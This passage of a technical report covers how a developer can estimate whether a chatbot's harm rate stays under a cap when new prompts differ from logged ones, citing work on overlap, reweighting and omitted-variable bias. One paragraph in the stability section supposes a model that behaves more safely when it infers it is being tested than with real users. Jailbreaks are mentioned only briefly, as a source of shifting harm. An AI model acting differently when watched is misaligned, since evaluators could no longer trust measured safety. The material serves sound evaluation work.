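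However, these results concern features a network has to discover. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that formal guarantees exist when the features are observed. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that two environments can be enough if the algorithm selects from a list of observed variables and enforces exact invariance. The two environments still have to differ in ways that expose the misleading variables. If they differ too little to identify the direct causes, the selected variables can still be useful for prediction in new settings. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) tested predictions of gene activity and found some practical evidence for this. In the harder cases, where an experiment had altered one of the predictors, using an invariant subset led to less severe mistakes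 than pooling all the data.

A developer therefore has good reason to start with features that people can name, such as the purpose of a request or the ability it would give the user, and to check whether their relation to harm holds across months and countries. The objection still applies to shifts unlike any in the logs. Twelve ordinary months in which a relation held are fair evidence that it will hold in the thirteenth, but little evidence that it will hold in a month when a new kind of jailbreak spreads.

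### Estimating harm for unseen prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when a developer can predict people's judgments of texts that nobody has judged yet. Their data are those used to train reward models: a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label L that records which response a person preferred. They write L(x; y, y′) for the label a person would give to these texts, whether or not the person ever sees them. Four assumptions allow a developer to estimate its average:

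1. Consistency: the recorded label is the one that belongs to the texts the person saw.
2. No unobserved confounding: no hidden factor influences both which texts people see and how they judge them.
3. Latent sufficiency: the texts affect the judgment only through certain features, Z. Some of these, such as the type of task, depend on the prompt alone. Others, such as factual correctness, depend on the prompt and the response together.
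4. Latent positivity: every combination of these features has some chance of appearing in the data.

Their proposition is that, under these assumptions,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Z = z],

where z stands for the features of the new texts. The expected label for unseen texts is thus the average label of observed texts with the same features. Without such features, every possible text would need a chance of appearing in the data, which is hopeless for natural language. The assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

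Confounding is likely in practice because the people who judge the responses often also write the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their labels might learn that jargon suits these topics and mispredict what a layperson with the same question would prefer.

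To apply the proposition to harm, a developer first has to replace the outcome, a preference label, with a score c(x, y) for each response by itself. A cap limits the level of harm, but a preference label depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so it stays the same if both rewards rise by the same amount. If an annotator prefers the milder of two sets of instructions for a poison, the label doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

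Preference data can also include responses from any source, whereas a cap concerns the responses of one particular model. Averaging over that model's responses gives a harm rate that depends only on the prompt, so a representation of the prompt, φ(x), is enough. But to be sufficient, φ(x) must keep everything in the prompt that affects the model's behaviour, including tricks of wording that a human judge would disregard. If the developer changes the model, the score may still depend in the same way on features of the prompt and response together.

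Consistency then means a recorded score is the one the current grader would give that response. Scores from a grader with an older policy don't qualify.

Confounding depends on how the developer defines harm. If a separate grader sees only the prompt and the response, the user can influence the score only through the text. This removes the confounding in the medical experts example, as long as φ(x) captures the relevant parts of the text. If harm means what happens to people afterwards, the confounding remains, because a user's age or expertise affects both what they ask and what they do with the answer.

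Latent positivity becomes the overlap condition, and it only has to cover kinds of prompt that occur in the new traffic. With these changes, the average harm on new traffic is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(z) E_Q[c | φ(x) = z] = Σ Q(z) E_P[c | φ(x) = z],

where the sums run over all kinds of prompt z. The first equality always holds. The second replaces each unknown harm rate in the new traffic with the rate measured on the logs, which requires stability and overlap.

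### How stability fails

In the running example, suppose adversarial prompts rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic as before, but users have also found better tricks, which raise the harm rate of these prompts from 0.3 to 0.6. Reweighting the logs still predicts an average of 0.003594. The true average is

0.94 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006594.

The error of 0.003 is the new share of adversarial prompts times the change in their harm rate. The result also exceeds 0.00498, the worst case calculated for a tenfold shift, because that calculation used the old harm rates. With the old mix of prompts, the better tricks would have raised the average only to 0.000888, below the cap of 0.001.

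In this case the developer could detect the problem by grading one response to each of 50 new adversarial prompts. About 30 would be harmful instead of the expected 15. Small changes in low rates are much harder to detect. If the harm rate of ordinary prompts doubled from 0.0001 to 0.0002, a sample of 50 responses would almost certainly contain no harmful ones at either rate.

A prompt's harm rate can also change when the mix of people sending it changes. For example, users may ask how many tablets of a medicine they can take in a day. A nurse may be checking a prescription, while a child may be about to swallow the tablets. Suppose the answer leads to an injury once in 1,000 times when nurses ask and once in 20 times when children do. If 95% of those asking are nurses and the rest are children, the injury rate is 0.00345. If the app becomes popular in schools and the split becomes even,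 the rate rises to 0.0255. The question may still be as common as before, with a density ratio of 1, and a grader who sees only the text would report no change.

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators who knew the user's circumstances found risks that other evaluators missed, and the gap was largest for highly vulnerable users. Adding realistic amounts of context to the prompts slightly improved the safety scores for these users but did not close the gap. So even when users describe their situation, the logs may not contain enough information to make a prompt's harm rate stable.

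The harm rate of a prompt can change when the model gets new tools. If a user asks a chatbot to clear out old files, a bad answer is only a suggestion, which the user can ignore. Once the model can run commands on the user's computer, a bad response to the same request can delete a year's work.

The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, has a similar effect. A model told to help with school homework may decline to describe a stabbing in detail. If another company builds the same model into a tool for crime writers and tells it to stay in the story, the same request may get a graphic answer.

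A new grader can also change a prompt's harm rate, for instance if its policy counts exact drug doses as harmful and the old grader's policy did not. The developer can fix this by grading the stored responses again with the new grader.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. For example, it may refuse to move money for an obviously fictional company but comply when a real customer sends a similar request. The harm rate measured in the test would then be too low for real traffic, even if both prompts are in the same category. The model can only infer a test from something in its input, such as a made-up name or an implausibly tidy scenario, so φ(x) could include these cues, but the developer may not know what they are.

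Adding information to φ(x) can make harm rates stable, but it often makes overlap fail. If φ(x) records which tools the model has, requests with and without file access become different kinds of prompt, and each may have a stable harm rate. Overlap then fails because the logs contain no prompts of the new kind. This is still an improvement, because a developer can see that a category is empty but cannot tell that a harm rate is wrong by looking at it. Adding information to φ(x) cannot separate the nurse from the child if nothing in the text distinguishes them.

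### Harm compared with what would have happened

Whether an answer harmed someone may also depend on how the person would have fared without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm in this way. They compare an action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. In a context x with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

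where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced and U measures how well off the person is. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default count as harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. But the first kills no one, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients the second kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

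If 20% of patients in a trial die with treatment and 50% survive without it, the share who die with treatment but would have lived without it could be anything from 0 to 20%. The trial can't narrow that range, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, whenever neither the action nor the default is certain to leave the person better off, expected harm can differ between environments where every observable outcome rate is the same.

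Suppose 2% of people who ask a chatbot about a symptom get worse after its answer, and 2% would get worse if it only referred them to a doctor. The answers harm no one if these are the same people, but if they are different people, the answers harm 2% of users and spare another 2%. New traffic could shift from the first case to the second while both rates stay at 2%, and even a randomised experiment would not detect the change.

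A cap on the grader's score c(x, y) avoids this problem, since the score depends only on the text. But when graders judge whether an answer gives a would-be attacker meaningful help, they have to guess what the attacker could have done without it. If the same instructions become easy to find elsewhere, the answer adds less danger than before, even though its text and perhaps its score stay the same.

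Some training objectives score only the context, the action and the outcome, as rewards and cost scores do. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some change in the environment will make any such objective favour needlessly harmful actions, even if the developer retrains the model afterwards. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the user at least as well with less expected harm. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

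A developer would need a causal model of what users would have done without the answer to measure counterfactual harm exactly, but outcome rates alone are enough to compute an upper bound. In the chatbot example, the bound is 2%. As long as both rates do not change, a cap of 3% on counterfactual harm will certainly hold, but a cap of 1% may not.

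## What if the logs contain few prompts like the new ones?

A developer can apply an old harm rate to new traffic only if the logs contain prompts from which to measure it. The overlap condition, also called positivity, therefore requires every kind of prompt z that occurs in the new traffic (Q(z) > 0) to occur in the logs as well (P(z) > 0). The logs can also contain kinds of prompt that users no longer send, because reweighting gives them a weight of zero.

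### A kind of prompt missing from the logs

Suppose the developer in the running example launches its product in a new language, which then makes up 2% of new traffic. The logs contain no prompts in that language. If ordinary prompts shrink from 94% to 92% to make room, the average harm is

0.92 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.02 × h_new = 0.003592 + 0.02 × h_new,

where h_new is the harm rate of prompts in the new language. The logs contain no information about h_new, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average could be anything from 0.003592 to 0.023592. A hundred times as many logs of the old kinds would make the first three terms more precise, but the range would stay just as wide.

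A developer who reweights the logs gets no warning of this. The weighted sum leaves out the new language and comes to 0.003592, the bottom of the range. Developers commonly rescale the weights to average 1, which gives 0.003665 and amounts to assuming that prompts in the new language are as harmful as the rest of the new traffic.

In this example, even the bottom of the range is above the cap of 0.001. Suppose instead that the 2% of prompts in the new language replaced ordinary prompts and the traffic otherwise matched the logs. The range would then run from 0.000586 to 0.020586, and the cap would hold only if the new language's harm rate, h_new, were at most about 2%. To check this, the developer has to grade responses to prompts in that language. Fifty responses without any harm would put h_new below about 6% with 95% confidence. That would lower the top of the range to about 0.0018, which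 is still too high to show that the cap holds.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) derives the same kind of range for medical treatments that some kinds of patient always or never receive. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of such patients. Researchers usually drop these patients and report the effect for the rest. A developer could likewise state the cap only for the 98% of traffic that the logs cover, but the model would still answer the other 2%.

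### Kinds with only a few logged prompts

Even when overlap holds in principle, the logs may contain too few prompts of some kind. Susmann and colleagues call this a practical violation, and collecting more logs helps with it. In a structural violation, prompts of some kind have no chance of appearing in the logs.

A common measure of the problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would be as informative as the reweighted sample. For n logged prompts with weights w, it is

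n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / (1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-square divergence, 0.133 in the original running example. The effective sample size there is about 88% of n, or 3,530 out of 4,000 prompts.

The effective sample size falls sharply when a few prompts carry most of the weight. If adversarial prompts rose from 0.1% to 10% of traffic and the other kinds shrank in proportion, the 4,000 logged prompts would have an effective sample size of about 370. At 50% it would be 16. If all new traffic were adversarial, it would be 4, about the number of adversarial prompts in the sample.

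Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such a collapse in effective sample size in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring model picks the best. They used one logged answer to each of 3,973 maths problems to estimate how often the chosen answers would be correct. A logged answer gets a large weight only if it would probably beat N − 1 others, and few answers would when N is large. The effective sample size was 3,973 at N = 1, about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512. The uneven weights here come from selecting answers, but uneven weights from new prompts would reduce the effective sample size in the same way.

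The collapse also affected their confidence intervals. At N = 256, intervals based on weighting alone were 0.63 to 0.74 wide, for an accuracy between 0 and 1. A second method, which combined the weights with a model of the rewards, gave much narrower intervals. But they contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the models, instead of the intended 95%.

A large effective sample size can be misleading too. In the running example, those four or so adversarial prompts represent 83% of the harm in new traffic. If a grader scores one response to each prompt as 0 or 1, the reweighted average has a standard error of about 0.0028, almost as large as the true average of 0.0036. The 4,000 logged prompts therefore provide only about as much evidence about harm as 460 prompts from the new traffic, although the effective sample size is 3,530. In about 30% of such samples, no adversarial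 prompt would get a harmful response, and the estimate would then average 0.0006, which is below the cap.

The formula gives 88% because it depends only on the weights, not on where the harm is. It also doesn't account for kinds of prompts that are missing from the logs, because those prompts have no weight. With the new language added, the effective sample size of the logged prompts is still about 88%.

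Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar problem with responses. They used one model's logged answers to 4,961 prompts to estimate the quality of other models and configurations. The raw weights gave an effective sample size below 1%, and a smoothing method raised it above 80%. The weighted estimates still put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Smoothing the weights couldn't make up for the logs having too few answers of the sort the other models typically gave.

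They also give a lower limit on the standard error of a reweighted average. For a kind of prompt that makes up a share α of new traffic and β of the logs, it implies

standard error ≥ σα / √(βn),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within that kind. For adversarial prompts the limit is 0.458 × 0.01 / √4, or about 0.0023, more than twice the cap. To reduce it to 0.0002, the developer would need more than 500 logged adversarial prompts instead of four.

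To avoid relying on such thin data, Susmann and colleagues propose setting a threshold and treating every kind of prompt below it as if it were missing. If the developer treats adversarial prompts this way, the average harm in the running example lies between 0.000594 and 0.010594, before allowing for sampling error in the other kinds. A conventional 95% interval from the 4,000 reweighted prompts would be about as wide, and it would assume a normal distribution, a poor approximation when the sample contains only one or two harmful responses to adversarial prompts. The developer can't tell from either interval whether the cap holds.

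### Why whole prompts rarely overlap

So far the prompts have fallen into a few broad kinds. If each exact text were its own kind, the logs would have little overlap with the new prompts. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Greetings and popular questions recur, but a long prompt with a pasted email or an earlier conversation almost never does.

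Describing prompts by a long list of features helps less than one might expect. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues study a stronger condition, strict overlap, in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017). Its one-sided form, which is enough for a cap, sets a fixed limit on the density ratio, such as w ≤ 10. Without such a limit, or some assumption about how the outcome depends on the features, no method can guarantee that its error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n.

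They prove that strict overlap lets the two groups differ only slightly when there are many features. If the features are uncorrelated in the logs and w is at most 10, the gap between a feature's mean in the logs and its mean in new traffic, averaged over all p features, is at most 3/√p standard deviations. That is 0.3 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.03 for 10,000. If the average gap is larger, some prompts must be more than ten times as common in new traffic as in the logs.

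The effective sample size can be small even when each feature of the prompts changes only slightly, because the differences multiply. Suppose a developer records 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of logged prompts and 55% of new ones. The mean of w² over the logs is 1.01 for each feature, so it is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, for all of them together. A million logged prompts would then have an effective sample size of about 48.

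The problem is less severe in real text because its features are correlated. A formal prompt, for instance, is also more likely to be long and about work, so these three features add less than three independent ones would. But as the number of features grows, strict overlap can hold with a fixed average gap only if almost all the variation comes from a few underlying factors. D'Amour and colleagues consider this a strong restriction.

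### Overlap in the features that matter

The developer needs overlap only in the features that affect harm. If only three of the 1,000 features do, the developer can ignore the rest, and the effective sample size rises to n/1.01³, or about 97% of n. D'Amour and colleagues describe this solution more generally. If a summary of the features, called a "prognostic score", contains everything that matters for the outcome, then overlap in the summary is enough. For a cap, this summary is a sufficient representation φ(x).

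Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent positivity condition applies the same idea to people's preferences between responses. They ran two experiments to test what happens when the relevant features occur in the data but some combinations of them are rare or missing.

The first used UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from 0 to 5 for how truthful each response is and how well it follows instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and labelled the response with the higher reward as preferred. They then trained reward models on the texts and labels, but not the scores. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The table shows how often the models picked the preferred response in unseen pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

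| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When the test had the same correlation as the training data, accuracy barely fell, even though the texts were new. When the test correlation was negative, the models trained on highly correlated scores did much worse. Their training data contained few responses that were truthful but ignored the instructions, or that followed the instructions but were untruthful, so it gave little evidence about which quality mattered more. The gap between the two tests grew from 4.8 points to 9.8. There was a gap even without any correlation in training, so the second test may also have been harder. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a model trained on the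 unaltered dataset would be roughly comparable to the third row.

Overlap did not fail completely here, because the rare combinations can occur even at a correlation of 0.9, and enough data would reveal their effect. Similarly, if nearly all jailbreaks in the logs are long, a harm predictor might perform well on next month's long jailbreaks and badly on short ones.

In the second experiment, some combinations of prompt type and objective were missing altogether. The experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every pair of responses had a judgment for both objectives. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time, where the two are unrelated, to always, as in the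 original data.

They compared three reward models:

- The base model received the objective as part of its input.
- The multihead model computed one shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a penalty when a second network could guess the objective from the shared representation. The aim was to remove information about the type of prompt that had no bearing on the judgment.

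When objective and prompt type always matched in training, all three models did well on new matching examples. On mismatched ones, such as judging the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests for help, their accuracy was just below 55%, close to guessing. Every model became more accurate on mismatched examples as the training data included more of them. The multihead model beat the base model, and the adversarial model did better still, especially when mismatches were rare. So the better designs helped models learn from a few mismatched examples, but did not make up for having none.

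This matters for a cap's graders because a cost model trained only on harmlessness judgments about prompts meant to provoke harm may score ordinary conversations unreliably, even if it does well on held-out provocative prompts. The experiment measured choices between two responses, not average harm, so it doesn't show how large the resulting error in a harm rate would be.

### Testing whether new prompts differ from the logs

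Before grading any responses, a developer can check whether new prompts differ from the logs at all. One method is the classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of logged and new prompts, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
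4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance. If P and Q are the same, it has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4m), where m is the number of test prompts.

With 1,000 test prompts, an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. The classifier's output also shows where the logged and new prompts differ. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that the ratio of the two densities equals the classifier's odds times a known constant, which is 1 when there are equal numbers of logged and new prompts. In that case, if a good classifier gives a prompt a 10 in 11 chance of being new, that prompt's density ratio w(x) is about 10.

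The test measures how much the prompts differ, not how much the difference affects harm. In the running example, the shift raises average harm sixfold, but the best possible classifier would be right only 52% of the time because just 4% of traffic has changed kind. For the exam season, which changed 9% of traffic and slightly lowered average harm, the best classifier would be right 54.5% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation, a test on 1,000 prompts with these classifiers would detect the exam season about 89% of the time, but the more harmful shift only about 35% of the time.

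Very high accuracy rules out good overlap in the features the classifier uses. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every pooled prompt has a probability of at least η of coming from each source, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. An accuracy of 99% means that some prompts are at least 99 times as common in one source as in the other. By a related result of theirs, at most 11% of the pooled prompts could then have density ratios between 1/10 and 10. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of good overlap, because the classifier may be poor or its features may leave out the relevant difference.

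Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied a test of this kind to their training and evaluation prompts in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a study of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses without a separate reward model. Their method, Staged-Competence, presents the pairs from easy to hard instead of at random. They trained three open models that had no built-in safeguards and tested them on three benchmarks of harmful requests: AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI.

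The prompts were compared by training a classifier on their embeddings, vectors of numbers that represent each prompt's content. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random benchmark prompt above a random training prompt, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The AUC was 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.998 for AdvBench. For two halves of the training data, it was 0.503.

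The benchmarks also had a different mix of subjects from the training prompts. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 14% of them in total, but 39% of the evaluation prompts. The rate of harmful responses was about three quarters lower after Staged-Competence than after standard DPO, both in these thinly covered categories (7.5%, down from 29.7%) and in the better covered ones (4.4%, down from 16.5%). Malware and cyberattacks, one of the thinly covered categories, made up 2.1% of training prompts and 11.8% of evaluation prompts. The rate of harmful responses in that category was 3.8%, down from 24.2%.

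So safety training can improve behaviour on prompts that a classifier easily tells apart from the training data. This may be because the classifier picked up differences in style. The AdvBench prompts that Kumar and colleagues quote are commands, such as one to develop a script that spreads malware, while the training prompts they quote are questions. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions may well refuse them when they are phrased as commands.

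The overlap also looks very different when prompts are represented more coarsely, by harm category. Every harm category in the evaluation also occurs in the training data, and none is more than about six times as common in the evaluation as in training. Based on the shares that Kumar and colleagues list, reweighting the training prompts by category to match the evaluation would leave an effective sample size of about 57% of the training set. But this would predict harm correctly only if each category had the same harm rate in both sets.

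The study can't show whether they did. It compares two training methods on the same benchmarks. For held-out prompts from the training data, it reports how well the models ranked safe responses above unsafe ones, but not how often they responded harmfully. Having few examples in training is also a different problem from having few in the logs. A model may learn to refuse malware requests from a few examples, but a developer couldn't use those few examples to measure precisely how often the model fails to refuse such requests.

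A high AUC is therefore a reason to examine the new prompts, but it doesn't prove that the cap has failed. The developer can sort the new prompts by the classifier's odds, first grade responses to those least like the logs, and compare their harm rate with the rate measured on the logs.

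## How does the way prompts are represented change the estimate?

The representation φ(x) determines which prompts count as the same kind. It must satisfy both sufficiency and overlap, but improving one tends to weaken the other. A coarse representation increases overlap by making logged and new traffic look alike, but it may be insufficient because it drops what causes the harm. A detailed one keeps the cause but leaves few logged prompts that match the new ones.

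### From one category to exact texts

Suppose the developer in the running example can't tell sensitive prompts from adversarial ones and puts both in one category. In the logs, this category makes up 2% of prompts and has a harm rate of 0.00049/0.02 = 0.0245. It makes up 6% of new traffic, so the forecast is

0.94 × 0.0001 + 0.06 × 0.0245 = 0.001564,

less than half the true average of 0.003594. The harm rate of the merged category has in fact risen to 0.0583, because adversarial prompts are now a sixth of it instead of a twentieth. Stability holds for the three original kinds but fails for the merged one.

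| Representation | Forecast for new traffic | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| One category for everything | 0.000588 | 100% of n |
| Ordinary / everything else | 0.001564 | 92% of n |
| Ordinary / sensitive / adversarial | 0.003594 (correct) | 88% of n |
| Exact text | none, as few new prompts have a match | close to 0 |

The effective sample size is highest where the forecast is worst. The forecast can also be too high. If sensitive prompts rose to 6% of traffic and adversarial ones disappeared, the two-category forecast would still be 0.001564, but the true average would be 0.000694. The developer would wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded the cap of 0.001.

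Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call this the fidelity–overlap trade-off, where fidelity is how well the chosen representation predicts the outcome. They study how a single feature of a text affects its readers, which requires adjusting for the rest of the text. In a test on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, they adjusted for two to nine categories of words. With more categories, overlap got slightly worse, but the estimates came closer to the true effect.

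The trade-off was harder to manage on real text. Lin and colleagues used Reddit posts to estimate which of two weight-loss drugs worked better, then compared the answer with a clinical trial. Embeddings from the MPNet model had by far the worst overlap of any representation they tested. Compressing them to 200 dimensions improved the overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. Two other embeddings of the same size as MPNet's had much better overlap, so the number of dimensions doesn't fully explain the problem. A list of just seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from each post gave one of the two most robust estimates. But every estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference between the drugs, so these results are weak evidence about which representation is best.

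### Observed and unobserved shift

A developer can only correct for changes that show up in the representation φ(x). Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, therefore divide a shift into an observed part, which the representation captures, and an unobserved part, which it misses. The representation can miss information because the text never contained it, such as the age of the person asking how many tablets to take. It can also miss information that was in the text but was lost when a model or a list of categories reduced the text to a few numbers, as happens when sensitive and adversarial prompts share a category.

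They begin with a standard correction for the observed part, the doubly robust estimator. Applied to a cap, it works like this:

1. On one part of the logs, train a model g that predicts the harm score from φ(x).
2. From separate samples of logged and new prompts, estimate w(φ), the density ratio of each value of φ.
3. Average the predictions g(φ(x)) over the new prompts. This step needs no graded responses to new prompts.
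4. On the rest of the logs, average the prediction errors, weighted by w(φ), and add the result.

In symbols, the estimate is

E_Q[g(φ(x))] + E_P[w(φ(x)) · (c(x, y) − g(φ(x)))].

"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right if either g or w is right. With the two categories above, suppose g wrongly predicts a rate of 0.01 for the merged category. The average prediction is then 0.000694. The logged rate in that category is 0.0145 higher than predicted, and the density ratio is 3, so the correction is 0.02 × 3 × 0.0145 = 0.00087. The sum is 0.001564 again. If g is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each category, so the estimate is still 0.001564.

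The estimate is also still wrong, because g and w depend only on φ(x) and so cannot correct for a distinction that φ(x) has dropped. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias.

### How large the error can be

Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on this bias from work on causal effects by Chernozhukov and colleagues:

|estimate − true average| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The table explains each factor and gives its value for the two-category forecast, assuming that the grader scores every response 0 or 1.

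| Factor | Meaning | Value | Can the developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when predicting the harm score from φ(x) | 0.0240 | Yes |
| ν | Root mean square of w(φ), which is 1 if φ(x) shows no shift | 1.040 | Yes |
| C_Y | Predictive power of the omitted information: C_Y² is the share of σ² that it would remove | 0.372 | No |
| C_D | Shift hidden in the omitted information: C_D² is the proportional increase in ν² if φ(x) included it | 0.218 | No |
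| ρ | Correlation between the omitted information's effects on predicted harm and on the density ratio | 1 | No |

The product is 0.00203, which is exactly the forecast's shortfall. The bound is exact here because ρ is 1, since the only omitted distinction, sensitive or adversarial, accounts for both the missed harm and the missed shift. If ρ, C_Y or C_D were zero, there would be no bias. A representation can therefore safely leave out a feature that predicts harm but hasn't changed in frequency, or one that has changed in frequency but is unrelated to harm, provided it isn't a proxy for something that is related to harm.

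The developer has to assume values for the last three factors, which Lin and colleagues call sensitivity parameters. They suggest benchmarking these values against information the developer has. One way is to remove a known feature and measure how much predictive power drops. Another is to treat a richer representation as complete.

In the example, the developer could remove the one distinction they have, between ordinary prompts and the rest. This gives a benchmark of about 0.040 for the product ρ·C_Y·C_D, and a worst case of 0.001564 + 0.040 × 0.0250, or about 0.0026. The true average is higher, at 0.0036, because the real product is 0.081, twice the benchmark. The method assumes that the missing information matters no more than the information removed for comparison, which is false here.

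### Tests of the bound

Lin and colleagues tested the approach on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of them. Some alterations change only surface details such as the numbers, while others change the logic needed for a solution. MATH stood in for the logs. They used GPT-4.1, which had probably seen the original problems in training.

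The standard doubly robust estimate overstated GPT-4.1's performance on the new problems for both kinds of alteration, and by more where the logic had changed. As Lin and colleagues increased the assumed strength of the omitted information, the worst-case bound eventually reached the true performance. This was inevitable, because a growing penalty will eventually bring any overly optimistic estimate down to the true value. They needed the correct answers to the new problems to find where the two matched, and the test doesn't show that someone without those answers would have chosen the right penalty.

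Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with word lists, with embeddings from older language models and with GPT-4.1 itself. For the problems with changed logic, most of the weaker representations gave a ν² close to 1, which indicates almost perfect overlap with the originals. GPT-4.1's representation captured a difference that the others missed. It gave a much larger ν², and its estimate was the least affected by omitted information. (One word list gave a negative ν², which is impossible for a real mean square and may indicate severe overlap problems.) Good overlap in a weak representation may therefore mean only that the representation doesn't capture what has changed. A developer could miss jailbreaks that reuse ordinary vocabulary in the same way.

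In the other tests, Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case under the bound and checked whether this improved their predictions on new data. On Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true strength of the omitted information was known, the advantage over standard doubly robust training grew with that strength. They then used two real datasets and tried eleven values of the product ρ·C_Y·C_D:

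- EmoBank contains sentences that readers have rated as positive or negative. The models learned from sentences whose writers had meant to sound positive, then rated sentences whose writers had meant to sound negative. The largest improvement came at a product of about 0.8.
- The hate-speech data came from two social media sites. The models learned from Reddit comments and classified comments from Gab. The largest improvement came at about 0.06.

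Performance declined beyond these values, so too much pessimism about hidden shifts made the models worse. The best value differed more than tenfold between the two datasets. If the developer in the running example used the hate-speech value, the worst case would be 0.0031, which is below the true average. The EmoBank value would give 0.0215, six times the true average, and a developer who trusted it might withdraw a useful model or make it refuse far more than necessary.

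These tests concern maths problems, the tone of sentences, hate-speech labels and votes on reviews, and none of them measures a chatbot's harm rate. They support the claim that a correction based on φ(x) can be too optimistic, but they don't show how large the error would be for a cap on expected harm.

### Representations trained to look alike

Some methods are meant to create overlap by training a network that converts each example into a representation. A second network learns to predict from this representation whether the example is old or new, while the first learns to prevent it from doing so. At the same time, a predictor learns the labels of the old data from the same representation. Researchers call the result a domain-invariant representation.

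Exactly matching the distribution of φ(x) in the logs and in new traffic would defeat the purpose of a cap. Every density ratio would be 1, so the forecast would be the logged average, 0.000588, however much more harmful the new prompts were.

These methods are meant for classification, but they can fail there too. Their usual justification is a theorem that the error on new data is at most the sum of three terms: the error on old data, the distance between the two sets of representations, and the lowest combined error any single predictor could achieve on both sets. Training reduces the first two terms but can increase the third, which nobody can measure without labels for the new data.

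Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example. The old data are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 if they exceed −1/2. The new data are numbers between 1 and 2, with label 1 if they are below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right for both. Adding 1 to the old numbers and subtracting 1 from the new ones aligns the two sets perfectly, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the old data now have label 1 above 1/2, while the new data have it below 1/2. Any rule that is right about a number in one set is wrong about the same number in the other, so the two error rates always add to 1.

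Zhao and colleagues also prove that, if a label is more common in one set than in the other, aligning the representations more closely raises a lower bound on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms that align representations this way are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ. A developer who fears that a cap will fail is worried about this situation, in which harmful responses have become more common. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with images of digits, accuracy on the new images rose quickly in the first few rounds of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the old images kept improving.

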